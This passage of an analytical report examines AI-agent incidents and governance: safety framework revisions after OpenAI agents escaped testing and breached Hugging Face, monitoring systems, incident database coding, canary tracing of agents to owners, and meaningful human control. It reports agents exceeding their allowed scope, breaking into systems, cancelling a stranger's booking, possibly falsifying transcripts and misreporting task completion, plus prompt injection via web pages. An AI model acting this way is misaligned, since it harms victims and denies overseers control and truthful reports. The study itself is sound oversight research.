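These percentages are invented, and companies rarely have estimates this precise. Anthropic reduces the problem by requiring its regular risk reports to assess overall risk as well as each kind of threat. Since its framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, the overall assessment may still contain little about most of the crimes described here.

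### Changes after the incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level. But on August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that level for its upcoming model Astra. The existing framework called for halting further development at that level until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards.

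OpenAI paused much of its work, but not all. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company stopped two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, along with many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity. Whether these pauses satisfied the framework depends on how one reads it, because being unable to rule out a level is not quite the same as reaching it.

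OpenAI announced the rewrite on August 18. In the meantime, it relied on monitoring, alignment and security measures as safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In the new monitoring system, classifiers flag suspicious activity, and automated investigators then examine the model's reasoning, actions and tool use. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and break in for GTG-1002, so an alert that quick could come in time to prevent a similar attack if somebody acts on it. The monitoring takes about 20 percent more computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

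Most of OpenAI's early changes concerned its own models in its laboratories. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. It also promised another framework to set out these practices.

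The first outside assessments are similarly one-sided, as none is mainly about criminal customers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and the other three will look mainly at alignment, monitoring and training. This focus makes sense after a summer in which OpenAI's most serious known incident had no criminal customer, but Aur0ra's attacks became public in August and the NorForge campaign in October.

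By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had begun to describe its defenses by stage. The document assigns containment to the research stage, and alignment tests and close monitoring to internal use. For outside releases, it puts protection against "misuse and misalignment at scale" under one heading. This arrangement suits delegated crime better than separate lists for misuse and misalignment, because a company can ask what might go wrong at each stage before it asks whose fault it would be. However, the shared heading does not prove that OpenAI tests the two dangers together.

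The editions of the Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks compared here came out before the attack on Hugging Face. Google DeepMind's April edition added the tracked levels and, as *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes, merged misalignment and AI research into one risk area, but it kept misuse in a separate chapter.

### Rules that cover both kinds of operation

Some proposals start with the operation and address intention later. Research on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" covers agents that could run a long hacking campaign by themselves, whether they work for a criminal or a government or have escaped everyone's control. The defender of a hospital network has to find and remove the agent in every case. Intention still matters for ending the campaign, because authorities can arrest a criminal or negotiate with a government, but neither helps if nobody controls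 the agent.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends measures against malicious actors and draws on the misconduct of the company's own agents in the same argument. It wants governments to require developers, services that run models, companies that offer them to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. Stronger security keeps out a malicious actor's agent and a misaligned one equally well. The proposal also suits OpenAI, because it spreads duties over many other parties after an attack that came from its own computers. That is a reason to look closely at how governments would divide the duties, though it doesn't make better security a bad idea.

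California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) combines misuse and autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a single incident in which an advanced model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Such incidents include those in which the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would count as extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition does not depend on whether anyone intended the harm, so it can cover an agent directed by a thief as well as one acting outside human control.

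OpenAI now works with both this definition and its own. On May 28, it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets the Californian law and the EU Code. In it, the company acknowledges that its older framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An attack that caused $2 billion in damage could therefore be catastrophic under Californian law but be only 1 percent of OpenAI's own $200 billion threshold.

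GTG-2002 would fall far short of even the Californian figure. It is also unclear whether the NorForge campaign's 1,200 attempts, which all came from one instruction, count as one incident or 1,200. Even a much larger operation might not meet the definition's oversight condition if a criminal read every ransom note and approved every break-in, because he would arguably be overseeing his agent.

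## How incident databases record who acted and who intended it

To find out how often criminals leave their decisions to agents, we need incident records that separate the user's part from the agent's. Public databases mostly have one field for who caused the harm and another for whether it was intentional. These fields work well for a scam email that a person wrote with a chatbot's help, or for a self-driving car that misread a road sign, but less well when a person wanted the harm and an agent chose the victims.

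### The MIT causal taxonomy

The best-documented fields come from the AI Risk Repository, a catalog at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built it by collecting 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and coding the cause of each in three fields.

| Field | Option | When it applies | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | 39% |
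| | AI | An AI system's decision or action causes it | 41% |
| | Other | Something else causes it, or the cause is ambiguous | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | It is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 34% |
| | Unintentional | It is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Other | The source does not make the intention clear | 31% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | It occurs before the AI is deployed | 13% |
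| | Post-deployment | It occurs after the AI is trained and deployed | 62% |
| | Other | The source gives no clear time | 25% |

Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it. The 41 percent therefore measures how often writers on AI risk describe an AI system as the cause, not how often AI systems cause harm. The catalog has since grown to over 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, so the current shares may differ.

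The definition of "intentional" includes a goal but doesn't specify whose. When Andrew's agent canceled a stranger's place in a gym class, the cancellation was an expected outcome of the agent's actions but surprised Andrew. A coder could classify it as intentional or unintentional, depending on whose expectations they consider.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database groups news reports by incident and has classified 988 incidents using MIT's fields. Its *MIT* page credits these classifications to an automatic process by Simon Mylius. The entity is listed as AI in 699 incidents (71 percent), a human in 281 (28 percent) and "other" in 8.

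The only option for an ambiguous case is "Other", which covers a fifth of the risks in MIT's catalog but less than one percent of these incidents. The actors in a real event are usually easier to identify than those in a general risk, which may explain much of the difference. But a delegated crime fits both the "AI" definition, which covers harm from the system's own decisions or actions, and the "human" definition, which includes the "improper use of AI systems".

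The published totals also show how little the two fields reveal together. The database classes 416 incidents as intentional. Even if every incident with a human or "other" entity was intentional, the number that combine AI with intention must be at least

416 − 281 − 8 = 127.

Many of these may well be ordinary scams, since the database has 193 incidents of fraud and manipulation. But the fields don't show whether the intention was a scammer's or one that the classification attributed to the AI system.

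The database also records the deployer, the developer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page lists that group as the deployer and Anthropic as the developer, and it treats the attacks on about 30 organizations as a single incident. These fields identify whose operation it was, but they would be the same if the group had approved nothing after the first instruction.

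The missing facts are often in the news reports attached to an incident. The database has 34 reports on GTG-1002. One of them, *Anthropic Warns Cyberattack Barriers Have Fallen as AI Capabilities Accelerate* (2025), reports that humans approved both the move from surveying to breaking in and the removal of data. It does not mention who selected the targets, so a coder would need another account for that, such as TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage*.

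### The OECD monitor

The OECD counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. Each entry in its monitor has an AI-generated summary and a short, unofficial explanation of why the event qualifies.

The monitor has at least seven entries on the Hugging Face breach. The earliest, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated July 20, names an autonomous agent as the cause but does not identify its owner. The next day, OpenAI identified its models as the attackers, and that day's entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), attributes the breach to a malfunction during testing. The explanation changes to "malfunction and unauthorized use" in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) and to "development and use" in OECD's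 *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), which covers both the breach and the wiki takeover, gives "malfunction and misuse".

Two more entries are dated July 28. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) attributes the hack to a "rogue AI agent". OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) identifies the system as ChatGPT, although the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model.

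Some of these changes reflect new facts that came out over the summer. But a researcher counting entries would count this breach at least seven times, and could classify it as malfunction or misuse depending on the entry. "Misuse" is an odd description, since no known user gave the agents a harmful goal.

### Four incidents under the three schemes

In the table below, "published" means that the coding comes from the database's own record. "Suggested" means an unofficial application of the scheme's definitions.

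| Incident | MIT fields | AI Incident Database (deployer; developer) | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Suggested: human, intentional, post-deployment | Published: the group; Anthropic | Suggested: use |
| NorForge campaign | Suggested: human, intentional, post-deployment | Suggested: the hacker; apparently Anthropic and DeepSeek | Suggested: use |
| Gym booking | Suggested: AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Suggested: Andrew; Anthropic | Published: "used and misused" |
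| Hugging Face breach | Suggested: AI, unintentional, pre-deployment | Published: OpenAI; OpenAI | Published: malfunction, development, use or misuse, depending on the entry |

The first two rows show the false choice between "human" and "AI". GTG-1002 was an espionage campaign that humans ordered. If a coder enters "human", the campaign gets the same code as an attack in which a person typed every command and asked a chatbot for advice. If the coder enters "AI", which the definition also allows, the code becomes "AI, intentional". The Hugging Face breach could get that code too, even though no human wanted it, because the agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and carried it out anyway.

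It is uncertain even whether the Hugging Face breach happened before or after deployment. Under the AI Incident Database's definition, a model is deployed once end users have it, so the breach was pre-deployment for most of the agents, which ran on the unreleased model, and post-deployment for the rest.

A database could let coders choose both "human" and "AI". That would be more accurate, but nearly every delegated operation would then be coded as both, whether the human chose each victim or only typed one sentence.

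### What ATT&CK leaves out

Security companies describe attacks using ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' methods that the nonprofit MITRE maintains. It groups techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, under 14 broader tactics. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used ATT&CK to study 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, extracted the methods and matched them to the catalog. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

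Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. A traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. They chose addition partly because of cases without clear intent. If an inexperienced user accidentally gets a working attack program from a coding agent, the intent is zero, but the program still deserves attention.

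GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in risk scores.

GTG-1002 stood out because an agent linked the techniques into a whole attack. ATT&CK has no entry for that, or for an agent that changes course or selects targets by itself. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for such behavior, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

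All 13,873 observations fit the catalog, but this is weak evidence against a gap. The researchers were looking for techniques to match with ATT&CK, so their method would probably not have recorded orchestration as a separate observation. A bigger weakness is that the argument for a gap relies heavily on one campaign, whose risk score already includes how much the model contributed. Most accounts used Claude for less autonomous work. For example, 560 developed malware with it, while only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered.

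MITRE has published its own coding of GTG-1002, which lists 26 techniques. In every description, "the adversary" acts, usually through Claude Code. According to one description, Claude collected data without human direction. According to another, the adversary reviewed and approved a report before data left the network. Both facts are in the free text, so nobody can search the catalog for attacks in which a human approved the theft.

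ATT&CK names the human throughout, which suits its purpose because a company defending its network needs to recognize stolen passwords regardless of who decided to steal them. An entry for orchestration would help the company prepare for faster attacks, but it would not show which decisions the user still made.

### Designed harm and emergent harm

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, uses intention rather than the acting entity to distinguish two ways that systems of interacting agents can commit crimes. In "maliciously aligned" systems, people deliberately direct agents toward an unlawful goal through design, training or deployment, so human responsibility is direct. In "unplanned emergent deviance", unlawful behavior arises from interactions among agents that nobody designed to do harm, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high together. Responsibility is then indirect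 and spread among many people.

GTG-1002 and the NorForge campaign belong in the first category, and the Hugging Face breach fits the second very well. The scheme doesn't cover the gym booking because it involved a single agent. This division avoids the false choice because an agent can make most of the decisions in a crime that a human designed.

Campedelli expects the results of a malicious design to be fairly predictable, since they follow from what somebody intended. That isn't true of an agent told to earn money by any means. A cautious thief who orders an attack on one shop and gets an attack on thousands fits neither category completely, because the design was malicious but the additional harm was unplanned.

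To apply the division, an investigator needs the instructions and settings that people gave the agents. For emergent harm, the investigator also needs the messages between agents. Whoever ran the agents usually holds those messages. Campedelli warns that even with the messages, it can be very hard to tell which agent started the harmful behavior and how it spread.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

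In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) also divide cases by intention, but they consider only the intention of the owner, the person or organization that deployed the agent. They call harm intentional if the owner deployed the agent to cause it and unintentional if the owner did not seek it. GTG-1002 and the NorForge campaign count as intentional, while the gym booking and the Hugging Face breach count as unintentional.

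Classifying harm by whether the agent's owner intended it has a practical purpose, because malicious owners, unlike honest ones, will try to avoid being traced. The classification is less useful for describing an incident. If a criminal hides an instruction on a web page and somebody else's agent obeys it and leaks data, the harm counts as unintentional even though the criminal intended it.

Anyone judging an owner's intention has to find the owner first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and found out from OpenAI five days later. Chocron and colleagues explain that the evidence is split between the victim, who sees what the agent does but not the account behind it, and the developer, who sees the account and the requests to its model but not what happens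 on the victim's computers.

Their method connects the two sides with a "canary", a distinctive signal that the agent picks up and passes on:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places the canary in something the agent is about to read, such as a web page or a reply to its message.
3. The agent includes the text in a request to its model, and the developer's log records it.
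4. The authorized body gives the developer the canary and a narrow time window.
5. The developer searches its logs and finds the matching session and account.

If the owner is honest, an unusual reference number is enough. A malicious owner could run a program that rewrites incoming text and removes the number. Chocron and colleagues therefore use several features that the agent needs for its task, such as the subject and layout of a page, because removing them would make the agent worse at its work.

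Any one of these features will appear in many innocent sessions, but a combination is rare. Suppose the body plants four features, each of which also appears in 1 of every 50 unrelated sessions. If they are independent, all four appear together by chance in

(1/50)⁴ = 1 in 6.25 million sessions.

Among a million sessions in the time window, the developer would expect 0.16 false matches. These numbers are invented, and real features are often related, which would make false matches more common.

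In tests by Chocron and colleagues, simple canaries almost always identified the right session, and more elaborate ones held up against attempts to remove them. But the method works only while the agent is still reading what others write, so Hugging Face would have had to use it during the attack. It can't trace a model that runs on the owner's own computers. It also leads only to an account, which may belong to another victim if the agent is like the one Symantec captured.

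Even after finding the account, the developer or a court has to read the instructions in the log to judge what its owner intended. Those instructions may include a false story about security testing.

### A record with one field per decision

An incident database could record both the user's and the agent's part by listing who made each of the six decisions: the user, the agent, the developer, somebody else, nobody or unknown. For each decision the agent made, the database would also need to record whether the person who set the task had approved the choice, left it open, or ruled it out, either expressly or by clear implication.

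| Decision | GTG-1002 | NorForge campaign | Gym booking | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | User | User | User | Developer; agents added one of their own |
| The victims | User | Probably user | Agent, ruled out | Agents, ruled out |
| The methods | Agent, approved | Agents, mostly left open | Agent, ruled out for the cancellation | Agents, ruled out |
| The use made of the results | User | Unknown | User | Agents, ruled out |
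| The limits | User and developer | Unknown | Nobody stated any | Developer |
| When to stop | Developer | Agents, left open | User | Agents, left open |

These entries are unofficial, and some are debatable. For example, Andrew never mentioned other members' reservations, so "ruled out" relies on what any reasonable user would expect. The record also needs a field for whether the user wanted the harm, because the decisions alone don't show that Andrew wasn't a thief. With that field, the record distinguishes all four incidents. It also shows an important difference between the first two, since the group approved GTG-1002's break-ins and the other hacker apparently left such choices to the agents.

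Filling in this record takes people much longer than an automatic classification. Suppose two coders work separately and spend 20 minutes on each decision, then take an hour of paid time to settle their disagreements. One incident requires

2 × 6 × 20 minutes + 1 hour = 5 hours,

or $300 at $60 an hour. Coding all 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database this way would cost about $296,000, but most don't need it, because no agent made a series of decisions in them.

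That estimate assumes that the coders work from published accounts and enter "unknown" where information is missing. Working from the raw record would cost far more. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, most of which failed. At one minute per action, reviewing them would take one reader 293 hours and cost $17,600, nearly 60 times as much as working from published accounts. That excludes the time needed to read the agents' messages to each other. A language model could do a first pass cheaply, but the coders would have to check its work, especially where agents may have falsified their transcripts.

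More funding would not give incident databases access to the evidence that companies keep private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep certain information about their agents and give it to investigators on request. An agent's written reasoning can be particularly useful because it may show why the agent chose a victim. But few companies have to share such material. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks that the EU's AI Act probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the law exempts testing before a product reaches the market. When criminals run the model themselves, only they have the full record, unless they leave a server unsecured.

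A database with little money could start by adding two fields, one for who chose the victims and one for whether the agent did anything that the person who set the task had ruled out. The first question can be answered from published accounts with reasonable confidence for three of the four incidents. For the NorForge campaign, the answer is only "probably the user", and recording that doubt would be more accurate than making coders choose between "human" and "AI".

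## Meaningful human control, the test from the autonomous weapons debate

Even when we know who made each decision in an operation, we still have to judge whether the human made enough of them. Lawyers and campaigners have argued about this for more than a decade over weapons that choose their own targets. A commander might send out such a weapon to destroy radar stations in an area, where it searches with its sensors and attacks whatever fits its description of a target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The user in Zhuhai, whose agent picked its own software and systems to attack, was in much the same position.

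The best-known answer is that humans must keep "meaningful human control", meaning enough control over an attack to answer for it.

### From a British campaign to the UN talks

The phrase comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British organization that campaigns for stricter weapons law. British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. But a military document had argued that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and legal if the system applied the laws of war properly. Article 36 wanted to know what the promise of control was worth. Even a fully autonomous weapon has a human who sets some parameters of its mission, and the paper considered this "clearly not sufficient". It demanded control over each individual attack, with at least three elements:

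- Information: the operator and planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting a target, the aim of the mission and the likely effects.
- Action: a human has to do something to start the attack.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

Two months later, a British minister defended a looser standard. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), he said that some defensive systems could operate automatically but a person always set the parameters. A thief who tells an agent to get card data from shops in certain countries has also set parameters. A human was therefore involved in every break-in that follows by the minister's standard, although no human controlled any of them by Article 36's.

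The argument soon moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's members agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings, which ran from 2014 to 2016. A formal group of government experts then took over. The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which does not settle the old dispute. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* quotes the group's chair asking whether humans can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target.

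The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a UN transcript. But the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on November 21, did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and a single country can block a decision because the convention works by consensus (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The UN's disarmament chief considered the outcome a "significant achievement", while one campaigner quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* considered it two more years of delay.

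According to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that rules had become urgent because it was becoming clear that AI systems could act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them.

### The American wording

The United States sets its own standard in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, which requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that humans must be involved in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually.

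A person can exercise judgment once, in advance, while control suggests being able to affect what happens afterwards. A thief who carefully chooses an agent, a kind of shop and a list of countries, then goes to sleep, has used his judgment but has little control over which shop the agent steals data from. A thief who gives those choices no thought but watches the agent and can halt it has control without much judgment. The experts' draft mentions both judgment and control, though its qualifier "context-appropriate" could weaken either.

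### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, complained that neither policymakers nor engineers had a detailed theory of what "meaningful human control" meant. They built one from the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for their everyday actions only if the process behind the decision responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven counted the machine as part of that process and arrived at two conditions, and a system must meet both.

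The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have acted differently if the reasons or facts had been different. Good results alone don't meet this requirement. One image program seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon may have hit only soldiers so far because no civilians were present.

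The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Neither the programmers nor the commander meets both parts of the condition, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though nobody meant to misuse it.

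The table applies both conditions to a thief's short instruction, the developer of his agent, and two of the incidents in which nobody asked for harm.

| Person or company | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| A thief who writes "get card data from shops in these countries" | Probably met, if the agent would have spared certain shops at his request | Met if he knows the agent can break in; he hardly needs telling that the shops would blame him |
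| The developer of the thief's agent | Not met, because it trained the model to refuse crimes | Partly met: its staff know what the model can do but not that this operation is under way |
| Andrew, whose agent canceled a stranger's gym class | Not met, because he did not want anyone to lose a place | Doubtful: he knew the agent used flaws, but perhaps not that it would use one against another member |
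| OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face | Not met, because it had ruled out other routes to the flag | Partly met: it knew that models sometimes used the wrong weakness, but had meant to keep the agents apart |

The thief does surprisingly well because his short instruction gives the agent few reasons it could ignore. A more cautious thief who adds "this shop only" gives it one more. A short instruction therefore doesn't prove that the user lost control in this sense. Tracking depends on how the agent would have reacted to a different instruction, which an investigator can't learn from the log of a single operation. With access to the same model, the investigator could run a simulation with an extra line telling the agent to spare pharmacies and see whether it does.

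The table also shows that an operation can be under the thief's control but not the developer's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition allows this because it does not specify whose reasons count. They could be a user's, a designer's or even a legislator's.

Herman Veluwenkamp wants a stricter condition. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) reports his argument that the system should respond to reasons that really count for or against an action, whether or not they move the user. An agent that obeys a thief would then fail the test, because the shops' losses are a good reason not to rob them. This avoids calling a well-run robbery "meaningful" control. But an agent that obeys the thief and one that ignores him would both be out of control, and an investigator has to tell them apart to decide whether the thief is responsible for a particular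 break-in.

### Control in the hands of a criminal

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a military version of the thief case, in which a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon does what she wants and she understands what it will do, so the case meets both conditions for meaningful control. She is also guilty of the attack. They conclude that such control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

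This limits what the weapons debate can offer here. A commander with a lawful aim can call off an attack if a family walks into the target area. Her control protects the family because the laws of war oblige her to stop the attack, and she may face a court if she doesn't. A thief has already decided to violate his duties to his victims, so his control does not protect them.

GTG-1002 came close to meeting Article 36's requirements, because the operators received information about their targets and had to act before each break-in could begin. Accountability was missing, but the targeted organizations would hardly have been safer if the operators had studied the reports more carefully. Both campaigns got into their victims' networks, but NorForge fails the test more clearly, since Article 36 thinks control stops being meaningful when a machine carries out many attacks that each need separate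 consideration.

Human approval does have one effect that requires no goodwill, which is that it takes time. The operators of GTG-1002 needed two to ten minutes to approve a break-in. At that rate, approving attacks on 1,200 websites would take

1,200 × 2 minutes = 40 hours, or 1,200 × 10 minutes = 200 hours.

One determined person could do that in the three weeks of the NorForge campaign. An approval step for each target would therefore only slow such a criminal down, and it would not do even that if he could switch it off, as the user in GTG-2002 apparently did.

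Outright prohibitions transfer better from weapons to delegated crimes because a ban on a type of weapon does not assume that its holder means well. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that autonomous weapons that target people could become easier for criminal organizations to get unless states ban them. The ICRC wants to prohibit these weapons and unpredictable autonomous weapons, and to restrict the rest. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to such a ban is a limit that the developer sets and the user cannot remove.

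### Giving up control on purpose

Suppose two extortionists use the same agent. One reads every ransom note before it goes out, while the other turns off all approval requests and goes away for a week. The second extortionist's ignorance, like that of the gang leader who did not want to hear the details, does not make him less guilty.

Philosophers usually trace responsibility back to an earlier choice in such cases. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he hits someone, but he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. The man at the beach likewise chose to let the agent extort people for him.

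The man at the beach is arguably responsible for more than the man who reads the notes. If the agent turns to a hospital, the man who reads the notes can still stop it, but the man at the beach made sure that nobody would. He put more people in danger for his own comfort, or so that he could later claim ignorance. Criminal law would treat much of this extra danger as a question of recklessness. But as with the gang leader, he may be less bad in another way, because a cruel threat reveals less about someone who never saw it. Either way, he remains fully responsible for the crime he set out to commit.

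Honest users give up control because they use agents to delegate work. Baum and colleagues apply coauthor Maximilian Kiener's theory, which separates being answerable from being blameworthy. An answerable person owes those affected an explanation, even if she did nothing wrong. She may reply that the agent acted properly, or that she could not reasonably have known about a gap in her instructions. If neither defense works, as in the case of an extortionist, she may be blameworthy.

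The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to respond to, and nobody has that opportunity with an unforeseeable harm. Kiener replies that the user had an earlier opportunity, when she could still take precautions against harm of that kind. That is a persuasive reason to expect an explanation from her, but it would be a weak reason to punish her or make her pay. Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate question.

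### Vague terms and nominal approval

Critics have long complained that the term "meaningful human control" is vague. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's institute for disarmament research (UNIDIR), points out that people began to use the term without Article 36's reference to individual attacks, so it could mean control over a weapon as a whole, over its critical functions, or over each attack. The user in the NorForge campaign could presumably stop his agents and had chosen the kind of site they attacked, but he had little say over any single break-in. Whether he had control depends on which of the three meanings is used.

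Tracking and tracing are a partial answer. *Meaningful human control* (2021) presents them as high-level requirements that engineers can begin to work with. But much of the vagueness remains, now in the word "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on tracking as a condition and still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which values the system should follow. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also warns that tracking is not value neutral. Philosophers can accept this vagueness, but a criminal law would have to be more precise, because people need to know in advance what it forbids.

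A more practical objection is that a human can approve every action without controlling any of them. Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. This had already happened in 2003, when an American Patriot air defense unit in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had misidentified the plane as a missile, and the unit had about a minute to decide. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

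Experiments have reproduced this tendency, known as automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people carry out a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert its users to events, they missed more of them than people working without it. They also followed its wrong advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

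A thief checking a ransom demand has more at stake than a volunteer in an experiment, so he may pay closer attention. But attention is hard for anyone to sustain. Baum and colleagues note that people who monitor a machine for a long time get used to its anomalies and become less vigilant. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that including a human guarantees little when the system's speed and scale far exceed human abilities.

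One reply is to train the human better. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want commanders to have a sound understanding of their weapons' functions and limits, though they doubt that official procedures alone will achieve this. They cite a list of things a general would need to consider before using such a weapon, including the presence of civilians, the chance that an enemy might take over the software, and whether anyone could switch the weapon off at once. Someone who types a one-line instruction to an agent on a phone is unlikely to go through anything comparable.

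Another reply is that control can come earlier. Mark Roorda argued that no human needs to approve the attack itself if commanders have followed NATO's targeting procedures beforehand. Peter Asaro and others insist on a human decision close to the time of each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require being nearby when something happens, but think he trusts existing procedures too much.

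Nominal approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that people can remain "in-the-loop", or legally liable, while unable to steer the system effectively. An employee who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day could be in that position, but a thief who clicks "yes" without reading is not, because he set up the arrangement himself.

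### Control over AI agents outside war

Baum and colleagues give the fullest account of what this kind of control could mean for AI agents. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's email and calendar, with dozens of items an hour. If she approved each action, she might as well do the work herself. If she only checked the overall pattern from time to time, she could notice problems too late. The agent might turn down one student's meeting request because the slot was taken, and the next because it came at short notice. Each refusal would be reasonable, but after a week her students would have lost most of their supervision.

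Baum and colleagues therefore want her to exercise control before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she writes down the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and the conditions under which it must ask her. Afterwards, she reads what it did and revises these instructions. In the terms of the weapons debate, the agent has to track her long-term commitments as well as the reasons for a single reply.

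Such instructions work only if the agent follows them and the user reads the results. Baum and colleagues cite a test by Shapira and colleagues in which some agents reported a task as complete when it was not, which would mislead anyone who relied on the agent's summary. They also admit that written rules and regular reviews can give the appearance of control without providing it. They think people should postpone using a high-risk agent if it cannot be made controllable enough.

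When an agent disregards reasonable instructions because its safeguards are faulty, the company that supplied it must answer for the resulting harm, and the user may have to as well. By this standard, Andrew would owe the other gym member an explanation, and Anthropic might owe one too.

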